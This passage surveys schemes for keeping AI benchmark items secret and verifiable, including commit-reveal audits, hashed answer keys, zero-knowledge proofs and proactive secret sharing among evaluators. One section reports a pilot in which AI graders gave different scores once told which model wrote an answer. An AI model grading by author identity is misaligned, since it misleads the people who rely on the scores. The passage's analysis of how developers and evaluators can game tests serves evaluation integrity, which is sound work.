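1. The contributor writes the test and a program that scores the answers, and registers a commitment to both. Anyone can later detect a change to either.
2. The contributor puts the questions to every registered model, keeps the answers and calculates the scores.
3. The server picks at least three reviewers at random and shows them small portions of the test, for instance as images, which are harder to copy. The reviewers check the portions against the commitment, rerun the scoring, and rate the test −1, 0, 1 or 2.
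4. The server averages the ratings, counting reviewers with better reputations more heavily, and works out how much the test will weigh in the models' scores.
5. The test counts until the server retires it. The server then publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews.

A test's weight is 0.7 times its average rating plus 0.3 times its contributor's reputation divided by 100. The reputation term cannot exceed 0.6, and the total cannot fall below zero. A test rated 2 therefore weighs 1.4 if its contributor is a newcomer with no reputation, and 2 if the contributor has a reputation of 200 or more. A test rated 0 weighs nothing from the newcomer but 0.6 from the established contributor.

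A contributor's reputation is the sum of the ratings of all their tests, plus bonuses for verified expertise. A hundred tests rated 2 are enough to reach 200. A patient contributor could earn that influence honestly and later use it on a few tests that favour one model.

### What the server and the model owners see

Having contributors write their tests separately protects the tests only if nobody else collects them. The coordination server stores "all artifacts" for audit and shows reviewers portions of live tests. Wohnig and colleagues do not specify whether the server receives a test's full text before the test is retired. If it does, its operator or an intruder could read everyone's live tests. Contributors could avoid this by sending the server only the commitment and, later, the portions that reviewers need.

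Model owners see all the questions, as in any test through an API. After one round, each owner could have a complete log of the live questions, whoever wrote them. Wohnig and colleagues claim that nobody can feasibly train on a test if its contributor is honest, but this overlooks the logs. Elsewhere they acknowledge that questions may reach a company's training data through its earlier models, and they expect a new model's score to become fair once those questions are retired. Their general proposal also calls for running models in a sealed environment, which would prevent this leak, but the prototype doesn't use one.

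### Comparing scores to find colluders

PeerBench's main defence against collusion is to compare a model's scores across contributors. If contributor A leaks its test items to a model's owner, that model should score suspiciously well on A's tests and normally on everyone else's. Suppose a model that would answer 40% of questions correctly without leaked answers takes 100 equally weighted items from each contributor. The table shows its expected scores, in per cent, if it learns every leaked answer.

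| What happens | A's items | B's | C's | D's | E's | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaks | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A leaks all its items | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 52 |
| A leaks 15 items | 49 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| A, B and C leak all their items | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 76 |
| The owner trains on half of all items from its logs | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

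The comparison easily catches A if it leaks everything. If A leaks only 15 items, its tests show a lead of 9 points, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. A check strict enough to catch A would also flag many honest contributors, especially with dozens of models to compare. But a leak this small adds only about 2 points to the overall score, so the comparison limits what one careful cheat can gain.

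When A, B and C all leak, D and E look like the odd ones out. A rule that penalises departures from the consensus would then punish the two honest evaluators. The last row shows the greatest weakness. An owner that trains on its own logs needs no help from any contributor and gains equally on everyone's items, so comparing contributors reveals nothing. (To gain this much, the owner would have to work out the answers itself.)

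Scores can also differ when nobody has cheated. A model trained on medical texts may be better at a hospital's questions, and the tumour challenge found differences between sites without any leak to explain them. The platform would need to investigate before taking anyone's deposit, and it might not be able to find the cause from the published logs. A contributor that wanted to harm a rival's model could invent bad answers for it. Reviewers who reran the scoring on those answers would get the same low score, unless the model's owner had signed the real answers.

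Reviewers can collude too. PeerBench measures a reviewer's reputation by how closely their ratings match the consensus, and with three reviewers per test, two who agree can largely determine that consensus. If 4 of 20 reviewers work together, at least two of them will review a given test about 9% of the time. Reviewers also see each other's ratings, so a lazy reviewer can earn a good reputation by copying.

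Wohnig and colleagues report no experiment on any of this. They do not measure how often score comparisons catch a leak or wrongly flag an honest contributor, and they do not say how large the deposits should be. They call for others to analyse the design's incentives and security. Forest AI, which employs some of PeerBench's designers, lists the platform as live on its product page, *AI Validation Infrastructure*, and advertises a "NeurIPS'25 validated methodology". NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, accepted the work as a position paper, so "validated" does not mean that anyone has tested the defences.

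### Auditing items that must stay secret

An evaluator that never leaks anything may still have bad items, as Epoch AI found when it reviewed FrontierMath. Retirement eventually exposes them, but by then they have affected scores for months. Until then, the evaluator can support its claims about quality by showing outsiders a sample, but if it chooses the sample itself, it has a strong incentive to pick its best items.

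Rajore and colleagues, who built TRUCE, instead let an auditor choose which items to check. The auditor draws, say, 100 item numbers at random, and the owner hands over those items. If all 100 are good, the auditor concludes that at least 95% of the set is good. A worse set would have at most a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of passing, or about 0.6%.

A dishonest owner could repair the 100 items after learning their numbers. To prevent this, the owner gives the auditor a commitment to every item before the draw. After the draw, the owner opens the selected commitments, and the auditor checks that the items match.

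The test-set owner could still pass the audit with one set and test models on another. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues propose that the test-set owner give model owners the same commitments and prove that the tested items match them. An enclave can check the items against the commitments before running them. In secure multi-party computation, the test-set owner would need a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

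Auditing small separate sets this way exposes more items than auditing one common set. To get the same assurance about a common set of 500 items, the auditor would have to read about 90 of them. If five evaluators each hold 100 items instead, the auditor would have to read 56 from each, or 280 in total. A single sample of about 90 items across all five sets would show that the 500 items are good on the whole, but it could miss one evaluator whose items are much worse than the rest.

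### A random draw that nobody controls

In TRUCE's audit, outsiders have to trust that the auditor drew the numbers at random and did not collude with the owner. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) presents NoCherry, a protocol that removes the need for this trust. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff all work at Forest AI, and the latter two also worked on PeerBench.

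NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Use Cases* explains why a random draw is not enough by comparing test items to athletes' blood samples. Once an athlete is drawn, the blood can only come from that athlete, but a holder can rewrite a digital file after the draw and so has to commit to it first.

Suppose A wants to prove the quality of its items. It computes a hash of each one, adds 32 random bytes called a salt, and hashes the result. The list of these salted hashes is its commitment. NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Service Specification*, an earlier draft, used plain hashes. With those, a model owner that had logged one of A's questions could guess the answer, hash the two together in A's format, and look for the result in A's list. A match would confirm the guess. The salt prevents this because the owner cannot guess the salt.

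A signs the list and sends it to several registration servers run by independent organisations. The servers receive only the hashes. Each server records when the list arrived, then waits for a number from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number on a fixed schedule.

NoCherry uses drand, a beacon that publishes a random number every three seconds and is run by a group called the League of Entropy. As in threshold decryption, no drand node holds the full key, and a minimum number of nodes must cooperate to sign each round. Any large enough group of nodes produces the same signature, and the hash of that signature is the random number. A smaller group can't predict or change the number. The US standards institute NIST also runs a beacon, which publishes a number every minute, but its users have to trust NIST.

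A must not know the number when it commits to its list. Suppose the beacon publishes a number at 12:00:00, 12:00:03 and 12:00:06. A signs its list at 12:00:01 and names the 12:00:00 round in it, so every server must use the number published two rounds later, at 12:00:06. Servers refuse the list from 12:00:05 onwards, which leaves a one-second margin for inaccurate clocks.

If each server used the next number after the list arrived, a list that reached one server at 12:00:02.9 and another at 12:00:03.1 would produce two different samples. A could then show whichever sample looked better. Karamuk and colleagues tested this rule with three servers and delays of up to three seconds between the first and last arrival. The servers used different numbers in 211 of 420 trials, and the samples differed in 208 of those. Under NoCherry's rule, servers that accepted the same list never drew different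 samples in 630 trials.

The random number and the list together determine which items A must reveal. Each server sends A a signed receipt with the list, the arrival time, the random number and the selected items. A then publishes those items with their salts, or shows them to auditors. Anyone who has the receipt and the items can repeat the calculation without contacting a server. If A does not produce a selected item, the audit fails.

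### Trying again until the sample looks good

A fair draw can still miss bad items. If ten items in a set of 1,000 are bad, a 10% sample has a 0.35 probability of containing none of them. If A can secretly draw five times and show only the sample it prefers, the probability rises to 0.88. The table, based on Karamuk and colleagues' formula, shows how the chance of missing every bad item depends on how many there are.

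| Bad items among 1,000 | Escapes one draw | Escapes at least one of five hidden draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

A holder can easily repeat the draw, because changing a single salt produces a new list and therefore a new sample. An earlier description, NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol*, recommends committing the same file repeatedly so that the beacon eventually selects it. Holders can use repetition to invite more audits or, if they are dishonest, to avoid them.

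Hidden attempts also weaken the threat of losing a deposit. With a single bad item and one draw, the holder is caught 10% of the time, so a penalty of nine times the gain is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that after five hidden draws, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

The protocol now stops repeated draws with a naming rule. Before A commits, the people who will rely on the audit fix its name, such as "A, safety items, audit 3", and choose which servers must provide receipts. An honest server registers only one list under each name. Suppose three servers are required and A has bribed two. The bribed servers will sign as many lists as A likes, but the honest one will sign only one under that name, so only one list can collect all three receipts.

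A bribed server could also accept a list after the random number is public and record an earlier arrival time. The earlier draft claimed that the beacon limits this backdating to about three seconds. Karamuk and colleagues concede that nobody can detect backdating from a single receipt. Having one honest server among those required also solves this problem, because that server will reject the late list.

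A still learns its sample before anyone else sees the receipts. If the sample looks bad, A could throw the receipts away, claim that a server was down, and ask for a new name. The people relying on the audit therefore ask every required server which list it registered under the old name. If any server has a list that A signed, A must complete that audit or fail it. They allow a new name only if every server answers and none has a list.

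This strictness can hurt honest holders, because one server's failure can make the whole audit fail. In the most reliable setup the team tried, all three servers accepted the list in 126 of 140 trials. The 14 failed trials had artificial delays of 2.5 to 3 seconds between servers, so failures might be rarer in practice. Choosing a later beacon round would also give slow messages more time.

### What NoCherry leaves open

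The naming rule does not help if A can pretend to be somebody else. Anyone can make a new signing key for free, so the benchmark's organiser has to tie each key to a known institution. The protocol also doesn't show that A committed to the right items. A could leave its worst questions off the committed list and still use them in tests, unless the evaluators check that every tested item appears on it.

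The audit also doesn't detect leaks, since an item that A has sold to a model owner looks the same as one it has kept secret. Each audit also uses up part of the set. Ten independent 10% samples of the same items would expose about 65% of them.

In the experiments so far, the three servers ran locally with the live beacon, so the results do not cover long-distance delays or drift between separate clocks. Computing time is not an obstacle, since a laptop committed to 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds and checked a receipt in about the same time or less. Karamuk and colleagues support their security claims with sketched arguments, not full proofs.

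The team plans to use NoCherry in a video benchmark whose test cases stay with separate institutions. Each institution would join only by invitation and run one node under its own name, which would supply the identity checks that the protocol lacks. The benchmark would also require each institution to reveal the selected cases. The team has not yet published any measurements from the benchmark.

### Committing to scores on a blockchain

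A grader can commit to a score just as a holder commits to an item. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, worry that AI graders change their scores when told who wrote an answer. They had seven models grade answers to 58 questions, first without and then with the name of the model that wrote them. On political questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B an average of 1.56 points more when the name was shown. That average comes from nine answers, and the pilot made dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of the differences it found are probably due to chance.

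Pardasani and Singh's remedy is for the grader to publish a salted hash of its score on a blockchain, a public record that is hard to alter, before it learns the author's name. The grader then reveals the score, and a program on the blockchain checks that it matches the hash. They demonstrated this on a local test ledger. The record proves that the grader did not change its score afterwards, but it cannot prove that the grading was blind, because somebody could have told the grader the name privately or the grader could have recognised the model's style.

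## Publishing tests while hiding the answers

A model owner that runs a test through its own API sees the questions, so three proposals publish the questions and hide only the answers. Every evaluator gets the same public file, so evaluators who pool their copies learn nothing new. But developers can study the questions for as long as they like.

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) replaces each answer with a hash. *CapBencher*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives each question several correct answers and publishes one at random. In *P⁴Bench*, a 2026 workshop paper, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues publish no answers and ask model owners to prove they have found them.

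| | What stays secret | Who still knows it | Tests it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashmarks | The answers | The experts who agreed on them | Questions with one exact answer that is hard to guess |
| CapBencher | The original answer, except that it is one of a few candidates | The test's creator | Questions with answers the creator can vary, such as calculations |
| P⁴Bench | The solutions | Anyone who made or solved the problem | Problems with solutions that a program can check |

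### Hashmarks

Bricman wanted to test what models know about dangerous subjects such as bioterrorism, where a published answer key would itself be a hazard. Websites have a similar problem with passwords. They store only a hash of each password and check a login by hashing what the user types. Hashmarks apply this to test answers in four steps:

1. Each expert writes questions, hashes the answers, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
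2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer those they feel sure about, hash their answers in the same way, and return them.
3. The auditor drops questions that too few experts answered or on which the hashes differ.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and hashes. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and see whether it matches.

The auditor can confirm that the experts agree without reading any answers. But the more experts the auditor requires to agree on an answer, the more people know it. Suppose five experts produce 500 items, and exactly three experts know each answer, with the items spread evenly over all possible trios. Each expert then knows 300 answers, and any two together know 450, so the method offers little protection against a dishonest expert.

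Outsiders can guess an answer, hash it and compare the result with the published hash, even though they can't feasibly reverse a good hash. To slow this guessing, Bricman suggests settings for argon2id, a hash function designed for passwords, at which one hash takes about a minute on one processor core. Each attempt also needs 100 megabytes of memory, which makes it harder to run many at once on specialised chips. The table shows how long it would take at that rate to try every possible answer to one question.

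| Possible answers | Number | One core | 10,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four choices | 4 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Names on a list of chemicals | 100,000 | 69 days | 10 minutes |
| Any 12 lower-case letters | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 180 billion years | 18 million years |

Slow hashing doesn't protect the answers to multiple-choice questions. One processor core could recover the answers to 500 four-choice items in at most 33 hours, while an honest tester would need over 8 hours to hash one model's answers.

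A long free-text answer is much safer, although attackers would try plausible answers before random strings and could have a language model rank them. If the right answer is among the model's first 100, they will find it in under two hours on one core. Bricman acknowledges this weakness but suggests that a model that needs so few attempts may already have had some of the knowledge.

Salting the answers stops attackers from reusing their work. Without a salt, they could hash the 100,000 chemical names once and look up all 500 items in the results. Hashmarks use the question as the salt, so attackers have to start again for each item, which increases the work from 69 days to 95 years on one core. Readers need this salt to check answers, so it has to be public and, unlike NoCherry's secret salts, does not prevent guessing.

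Hashing also requires identical wording. If one expert writes "sulfuric acid" and another "sulphuric acid", their hashes won't match and the auditor will drop the question. Bricman recommends standard notations such as SMILES, which describes a chemical structure as a line of text. One molecule can have several valid SMILES strings, so everyone must also follow the same rules for choosing one.

Hashmarks do not stop anyone from lying about the result. A developer could claim that its model failed a bioweapons test that it had passed. The questions may also alert malicious readers to topics worth investigating. Bricman considers releasing the test in stages, where the answers to one batch provide the key to the next, but this would make the protocol more complex.

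### CapBencher's ceiling on honest scores

Suppose a question reads, "Multiply 17 by 23, then add either 0 or 1." Both 391 and 392 are correct. The test's creator tosses a coin and publishes 392 as the only accepted answer. A model that multiplies perfectly has a 50% chance of matching it. If every question works this way, no model's expected score can exceed 50% without information from the answer key. Statisticians call this ceiling the Bayes accuracy.

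On 500 such items, a perfect model would get 250 right on average and would have a less than 1% chance of getting 277 or more. A score that high is therefore strong evidence that the model has learned the coin tosses, either through training or because its developers repeatedly chose the version that scored best. *CapBencher* reports that the method accurately detected overfitting across a range of benchmarks, models and training methods.

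The alarm is less sensitive for weak models. A model that can solve 40% of the problems should score 20%. If it memorises a fraction *f* of the key, its expected score is *f* + 0.2(1 − *f*), which reaches 277 out of 500 only when *f* is about 44%, compared with about 11% for a perfect model.

The creator could run a more sensitive check by looking only at items where the model gave one of the two correct answers. About half of these should match the key, however weak the model is. If the 40% model memorised the key for 50 items, it would answer about 230 items correctly and match the key on about 140 of them, instead of the expected 115. Chance would produce a result that high less than once in a thousand tests.

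Neither check can detect training on the questions alone. A developer could pay experts to solve the problems and train its model on both correct answers to each one. The model would then score about 50%, the same as a model that had mastered the subject without training on the test. A creator who leaked the original answers could help a developer do this without triggering either check.

The random answers also make it harder to compare models. The table shows the expected scores on 500 items for two models, one that can solve 40% of the problems and one that can solve 50%.

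| Correct answers per question | Ceiling | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 200 | 250 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 100 | 125 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 20% | 40 | 50 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10% | 20 | 25 | 0.8 |

Allowing more possible answers per question hides the original answer better, but it makes chance more likely to reverse the ranking. With two possible answers per question, the creator would need nearly three times as many questions to separate these models as clearly as an ordinary test does.

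An earlier workshop version, *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?*, presents the method as a way to avoid trusting a single organisation. Anyone can run the test and calculate the score, though they still rely on the creator for correct answers and fair coin tosses.

### What a P⁴Bench proof establishes

P⁴Bench uses two kinds of problem that are hard to solve but easy to check. In Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the model must find true-or-false values that meet a long list of conditions. In a discrete logarithm problem, it must find an unknown exponent. A small version, using the toy numbers from the five-evaluator example, is to find the exponent for which that power of 8 leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 103. The answer is 11, and anyone can check it without an answer key.

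If the model owner published the 11, later models could learn it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner show that it knows the answer without revealing it. Schnorr's classic method illustrates how:

1. The owner draws a random number, say 5, and publishes 8⁵ = 14 modulo 103.
2. The checker sends a random challenge, say 3.
3. The owner replies with 5 + 3×11 = 38, which is 4 modulo 17.
4. The checker confirms that 8⁴ and 14 × 23³ both leave 79 after division by 103.

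The random 5 hides the 11 in the reply. Someone who did not know the answer could prepare a first number that worked for one challenge, but it would fail on the other sixteen. With numbers of realistic size, the chance of a successful bluff is negligible.

P⁴Bench uses zk-SNARKs, which are short proofs that anyone can check later without exchanging messages with the owner. Zhao and colleagues report that the test distinguished leading models by ability, and they say the proofs are practical to make and check.

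That cost covers only checking an answer. The public can verify that the model owner has a correct solution, but not that its model found it, because an engineer could have run an ordinary SAT solver. A developer could also train a model on a solver's answers to the published problems, so the subtitle's claim that the framework is "contamination-proof" is too strong.

Proving that a particular model produced an answer is much harder. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a language model separately and links the proofs with commitments. The paper measures proofs only for small components and projects the performance for a model the size of GPT-2. The company running the model still sees the prompt.

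### Models built to pass a certified test

A valid proof about the right model can still mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) examined nine published systems in which a model owner commits to a model and proves in zero knowledge that it meets some standard on an auditor's data. Six were at least partly vulnerable to an owner who sees the data before committing.

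In their example, an insurer wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. It trains a decision tree on the audit cases with their correct labels, plus slightly altered copies of each case labelled "deny". The tree gets every audit case right and denies nearly every other claim. The insurer can prove that it followed the training procedure honestly, because the deception is in the training data.

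In one of Luck and colleagues' attacks, a model got over 99% of the audit cases right but less than 30% of new cases from the same source. Common statistical tests did not reveal that the training data were unusual. The main experiments used decision trees on six public datasets, and preliminary ones suggest that the attack also works on neural networks.

This is a problem for any test whose questions are public before the developer finishes its model. Luck and colleagues propose that the owner commit to the model first. The auditor then draws fresh items, and the owner proves its result on those. For *n* items, the chance of wrongly passing or failing a model is at most 2e^(−2*n*δ²), where 2δ is the margin between an error rate that should pass and one that should fail. With 10,000 items, a margin of 4 percentage points keeps this chance below 0.1%. With 500 items, this conservative formula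 requires about 17 points.

The auditor also can't safely reuse items the owner has seen. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls efficient audits of this kind "largely open" for large language models and presents a prototype that proves claims about a committed model while hiding its weights.

### Checking a score by repeating part of the test

An auditor who is allowed to run the model needs no proof about its internal calculations. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026), the owner runs the full test and the auditor repeats a small part of it.

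Suppose a model's owner records whether the model answered each of 500 items correctly and claims a score of 60% when the true score is 40%. At least 100 entries in the record must be false, so an auditor who repeats 20 random items has about a 99% chance of finding one. If the owner inflated the score by only 5 points, the auditor would need to repeat about 60 items for a 96% chance. The owner must commit to the record before the audit, as the test-set owner does in TRUCE's audit.

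In general, to check a score to within a margin *g*, the owner needs on the order of 1/*g*² evaluations, but the auditor needs only on the order of 1/*g*. This saves the most when experts have to grade each answer. The method also works if the two sides' graders sometimes disagree, as long as the margin is more than twice their average disagreement. For example, if they differ on 3% of answers, the auditor can check claims only to a margin wider than 6 percentage points.

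Couteau and colleagues suggest a method that hides nothing from the auditor. To keep the owner from preparing for the test, they would generate the items from a lottery result or a randomness beacon after the owner has fixed its model. Everyone can then reconstruct the same test. The owner runs it once, and any number of auditors can each check a few items. But a model that scores well on generated items may not do as well in real use. If the test used real cases instead, each auditor would have to collect a larger sample itself, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange with the owner can avoid this.

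Some tests already generate their items. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) describes a program that turns a starting number into a logic puzzle hidden in a stack of fictional documents and proves that the puzzle has exactly one solution. If the starting number came from a beacon, evaluators would have no stored items to protect. Eisner warns that a developer could still overfit a model by training it on the generator's output.

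### Tasks without a single answer

Many research problems have no answer that a tester can hash. Two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely have the same wording, so comparing hashes would reject almost every correct proof. In a 2026 experiment called First Proof, mathematicians posted ten problems whose solutions they had not yet published, and gave AI companies and the public a week to solve them. AI systems solved at least six, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, but the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet. If the solver writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check it, and the owner could in principle prove in zero knowledge that the check succeeded.

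AI agents are often asked to produce a working program or change a set of files, and testers grade the result by running their own checks. If testers publish those checks, a developer can train its agent to pass them without doing the job properly. Security exercises in which the agent must find a random string on a target computer are an exception. Testers can safely publish a hash of a 32-character random string because nobody could guess the string. They would still have to keep the computer's files from recipients, who could search them for the string.

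## Keeping key shares safe as years pass and evaluators change

Key shares do not expire. A thief who copies A's share in 2026, B's in 2028 and C's in 2030 can open the hidden set just as well as one who copies all three on the same night. Shares that evaluators sell or give away in different years add up in the same way. The three-of-five rule therefore protects the set less with every year it stays in use.

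### Replacing the shares but not the key

Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, modelled an attacker of this kind, which cryptographers call a mobile adversary. It moves through a network while the defenders clean machines as fast as it infects new ones. Only a limited fraction of the machines is infected at any moment, but over time the attacker may reach all of them. Under ordinary secret sharing, it eventually collects enough shares to recover the secret, because it keeps every share it has copied.

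Changing the key would not stop such an attacker. The attacker may have a copy of the old encrypted file, since the design does not require evaluators to keep it secret, and three shares of the old key would still open it. In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues instead keep the same secret and replace its shares at regular intervals, so that old shares cannot be combined with new ones. They point out that if a secret has to last five years, replacing the shares weekly cuts the time an attacker has to collect enough of them from five years to one week.

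The original shares in the toy example lie on the curve 11 + 3x + 5x², modulo 17. To refresh them, the evaluators add a second curve that is zero at x = 0, such as g(x) = 4x + 9x². The secret is the value at x = 0, so it remains 11.

| Evaluator | Old share | Value of g | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| C | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| E | 15 | 7 | 5 |

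A, B and C now compute 3×15 − 3×13 + 5 = 11. A thief who has A's and B's old shares, 2 and 3, and C's new one, 5, gets 3×2 − 3×3 + 5 = 2. This doesn't even narrow down the secret, because the thief does not know how much g added to C's share. Even four shares are no more use if two are old and two are new.

No single evaluator may choose g, since anyone who knew it could update stolen shares, for instance by adding 13 to A's. As in distributed key generation, each evaluator contributes its own random curve, here with no constant term, and g is the sum of all five. An evaluator that included a constant term would change the key and lock everyone out. The others would detect this from the commitments, because the published value for a constant of zero is always 8⁰ = 1. The joint public key stays at 23, so item authors can keep using it. If each of the 500 items has its own key, the evaluators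 must refresh all 500, but each evaluator only needs to send a 16-kilobyte message to each of the others.

An intruder who copied B's private communication key along with its share could read the values that the others send to B and use them to update B's old share, 3, to its new one, 13. Herzberg and colleagues therefore renew the communication keys as well. Evaluators also have to agree on which shares are current. If C missed the refresh and still used its 14, A, B and C would produce 3 instead of 11, even if all three acted honestly. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this by tying each request to a certificate for the current period.

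Herzberg and colleagues also show how the other holders can rebuild a lost share. If E loses its new share, A, B and C can each send E one term of the sum 3×15 − 8×13 + 6×5 = −29, which gives E's share, 5, modulo 17. They first add random numbers that cancel out in the sum, so E learns only the total. When Moti Yung, who co-wrote both the 1991 and the 1995 paper, lost his key, the other IACR trustees could not rebuild it because their election needed all three keys.

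The security proof assumes that fewer than half of the holders are corrupt or unavailable in any period. With five evaluators, that allows at most two such holders, so the highest threshold the proof covers is three.

### A five-year risk estimate

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance per year of obtaining each share, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance of obtaining any given share is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and the chance of obtaining at least three of the five is about 8%. If the shares are refreshed at the end of each year, the attacker needs at least three from the same year. The chance of that is 0.12% a year, or about 0.6% over five years.

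This estimate assumes that the computers are free of intruders when each refresh starts. Herzberg and colleagues likewise assume that administrators can remove intruders once they detect them, for instance by reinstalling the software. An intruder who stays in B's computer unnoticed receives every new share as it arrives. If every intruder stayed unnoticed, the risk would remain at 8% however often the evaluators refreshed the shares.

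Collusion breaks the assumption of independence. A model owner that has bribed A has a reason to approach B next, and A may help persuade B. The three commercial laboratories in the example depend on the same customers, so whatever tempts one probably tempts the others. A bribed evaluator also takes part in the refresh, so it can sell its new share too.

Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a single event exposes three current shares. The event could be a deal among the laboratories or a flaw in software that three evaluators all use. The table shows the chance of losing the test set within five years.

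| Refresh | Independent thefts only | With the 1% common risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Yearly | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Monthly | 0.005% | 4.9% |

Monthly refreshes nearly eliminate the risk from independent thefts but barely lower the total risk, because three colluders can pool shares from the same month. The 5% and 1% figures are invented, and nobody has measured such rates for AI evaluators. But even a small chance of collusion soon outweighs the risk that refreshing removes, so after the first yearly refresh, evaluators would gain more from choosing independent members than from refreshing more often.

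### Admitting and removing evaluators

Suppose E leaves and a new evaluator, F, takes its place. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) uses the same three-of-five rule to show why it is unsafe for E to hand its share to F. An attacker might control A and B before the change and F afterwards. Since E's old share is on the same curve as A's and B's, the attacker would then have the three shares needed to recover the key.

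The old holders split their shares again among the new group, using a method that *How to reshare a secret* (2024) traces to work from 1988 and 2002. A picks a random curve that starts at its share of 15, such as 15 + 2x + x². B uses 13 + x + 3x², and C uses 5 + 2x + 2x². Each sends every member of the new group one point on its curve. F, whose number is 6, receives 12 from A, 8 from B and 4 from C. It combines them with the usual multipliers and gets 3×12 − 3×8 + 4 = 16.

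A, B, C and D each do the same with the points for their own numbers. The five results lie on a new curve, 11 + 5x + 13x², which has the same secret and is otherwise unrelated to the old one. Nobody has revealed a share or assembled the key. The same method can also raise the threshold. If A, B and C had drawn cubic curves, the new group would need four shares to open an item.

Cheating is harder to handle when the group changes, because an attacker may control two members of the old group and two different members of the new one. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) temporarily requires more shares during the handover. It hides the secret in a polynomial with two variables, which lets the group switch between two ways of sharing it. If three shares are normally enough to open the secret, five are needed during the handover, so the attacker's four are not enough. The new group then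 refreshes its shares and switches back to requiring three.

At least five old members have to take part to guarantee that the handover succeeds even if two of them send false data. E must therefore stay until the handover ends. If E might close down without warning, the evaluators should start with a group of six.

In Maram and colleagues' tests, a handover in a group of 100 spread over several continents took 4.5 seconds and about 2.3 megabytes of traffic, so neither time nor traffic is an obstacle for five evaluators. However, the protocol may not be ready for use. Its fast version can detect cheating without identifying who cheated, and the group then has to start again with a slower version. Yurek, Xiang and colleagues, in *Long Live The Honey Badger*, criticise existing protocols of this kind for handling faults badly. The project's code page, CHURP, describes the software as an academic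 prototype not meant for deployment. A design document from the blockchain project Oasis, *Secret Sharing Schemes (CHURP)* (2025), proposes using the protocol to manage keys inside enclaves.

Threshold groups with changing members exist outside AI testing. The League of Entropy, which runs the drand randomness beacon, evaluated and voted on new members every quarter, according to drand's *QRL joins League of Entropy* (2021). Candidates first run a node on a test network. The League also has former members, whom drand lists. Before resharing, drand nodes compare a hash of the group's configuration to check that they are starting from the right group.

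### Mergers and new thresholds

If B and C merge, one company holds two shares and needs only one partner to open the set. An intruder in its network might also find both shares. The remaining evaluators can reshare so that the merged company receives a single share, but then there are only four holders. Under a three-of-four rule, two colluders still cannot open the set, but only one evaluator can be absent. Two corrupt holders would also be half the group, which is more than Herzberg and colleagues' proof allows. Recruiting a fifth evaluator at the same time avoids both problems.

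Adding holders without raising the threshold makes theft easier. If any three holders can open the set, going from five holders to six raises the number of possible trios from ten to 20. If each share has a 5% chance of being stolen each year and shares are refreshed yearly, the risk that independent thefts expose the set within five years rises from 0.6% to 1.1%. A four-of-seven rule would lower that risk to about 0.1% and would still work with three evaluators absent.

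Lowering a threshold is simple. To go from three-of-five to two-of-five, the evaluators can publish one extra point on the curve, and any two of them can then supply the other two points needed. Maram and colleagues use a similar idea, with imaginary members whose shares are public. Raising a threshold is less reliable, because after a move from three-of-five to four-of-seven, three evaluators who kept their old shares can still use them to open the set.

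### Why evaluators cannot prove deletion

Refreshing does not cancel old shares, which can still be combined with others from the same period. Suppose E has left but still has its share, 5, and A and B secretly kept their shares from the same period, 15 and 13. The three compute 11×15 + 4×13 + 3×5 = 232, which is 11 modulo 17. Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares* warns of the same danger in a system for joint digital signatures, where a removed member can conspire with a current one who kept an old share.

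One old share is harmless by itself. The old shares become useless once at least three of the five holders have deleted theirs, since at most two then remain. But if E leaves in 2027, D in 2028 and C in 2029, and all three kept their shares from early 2027, they can open the set together, however often their successors have refreshed. If the evaluators use one joint public key throughout, the 2027 shares also open items written in 2029, because a refresh preserves the key. Using a new key for each year's new items would prevent that.

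An evaluator can sign a statement that it has deleted its share, and an auditor can inspect its computers, but neither step rules out a copy on a memory stick. Bartusek and Raizes (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Certified Deletion*, explain that no one can prove deletion of a share made of ordinary data, because the holder could have copied it first. In their scheme, each share includes a quantum state. To delete the share, the holder makes a measurement that destroys the useful information and produces a certificate that the dealer can check. The secret then stays safe even if an attacker later gets enough shares that they would normally reveal it, provided that too few of them remain undeleted. The scheme is theoretical, and evaluators would have to preserve quantum states for as long as they wanted to keep the test set.

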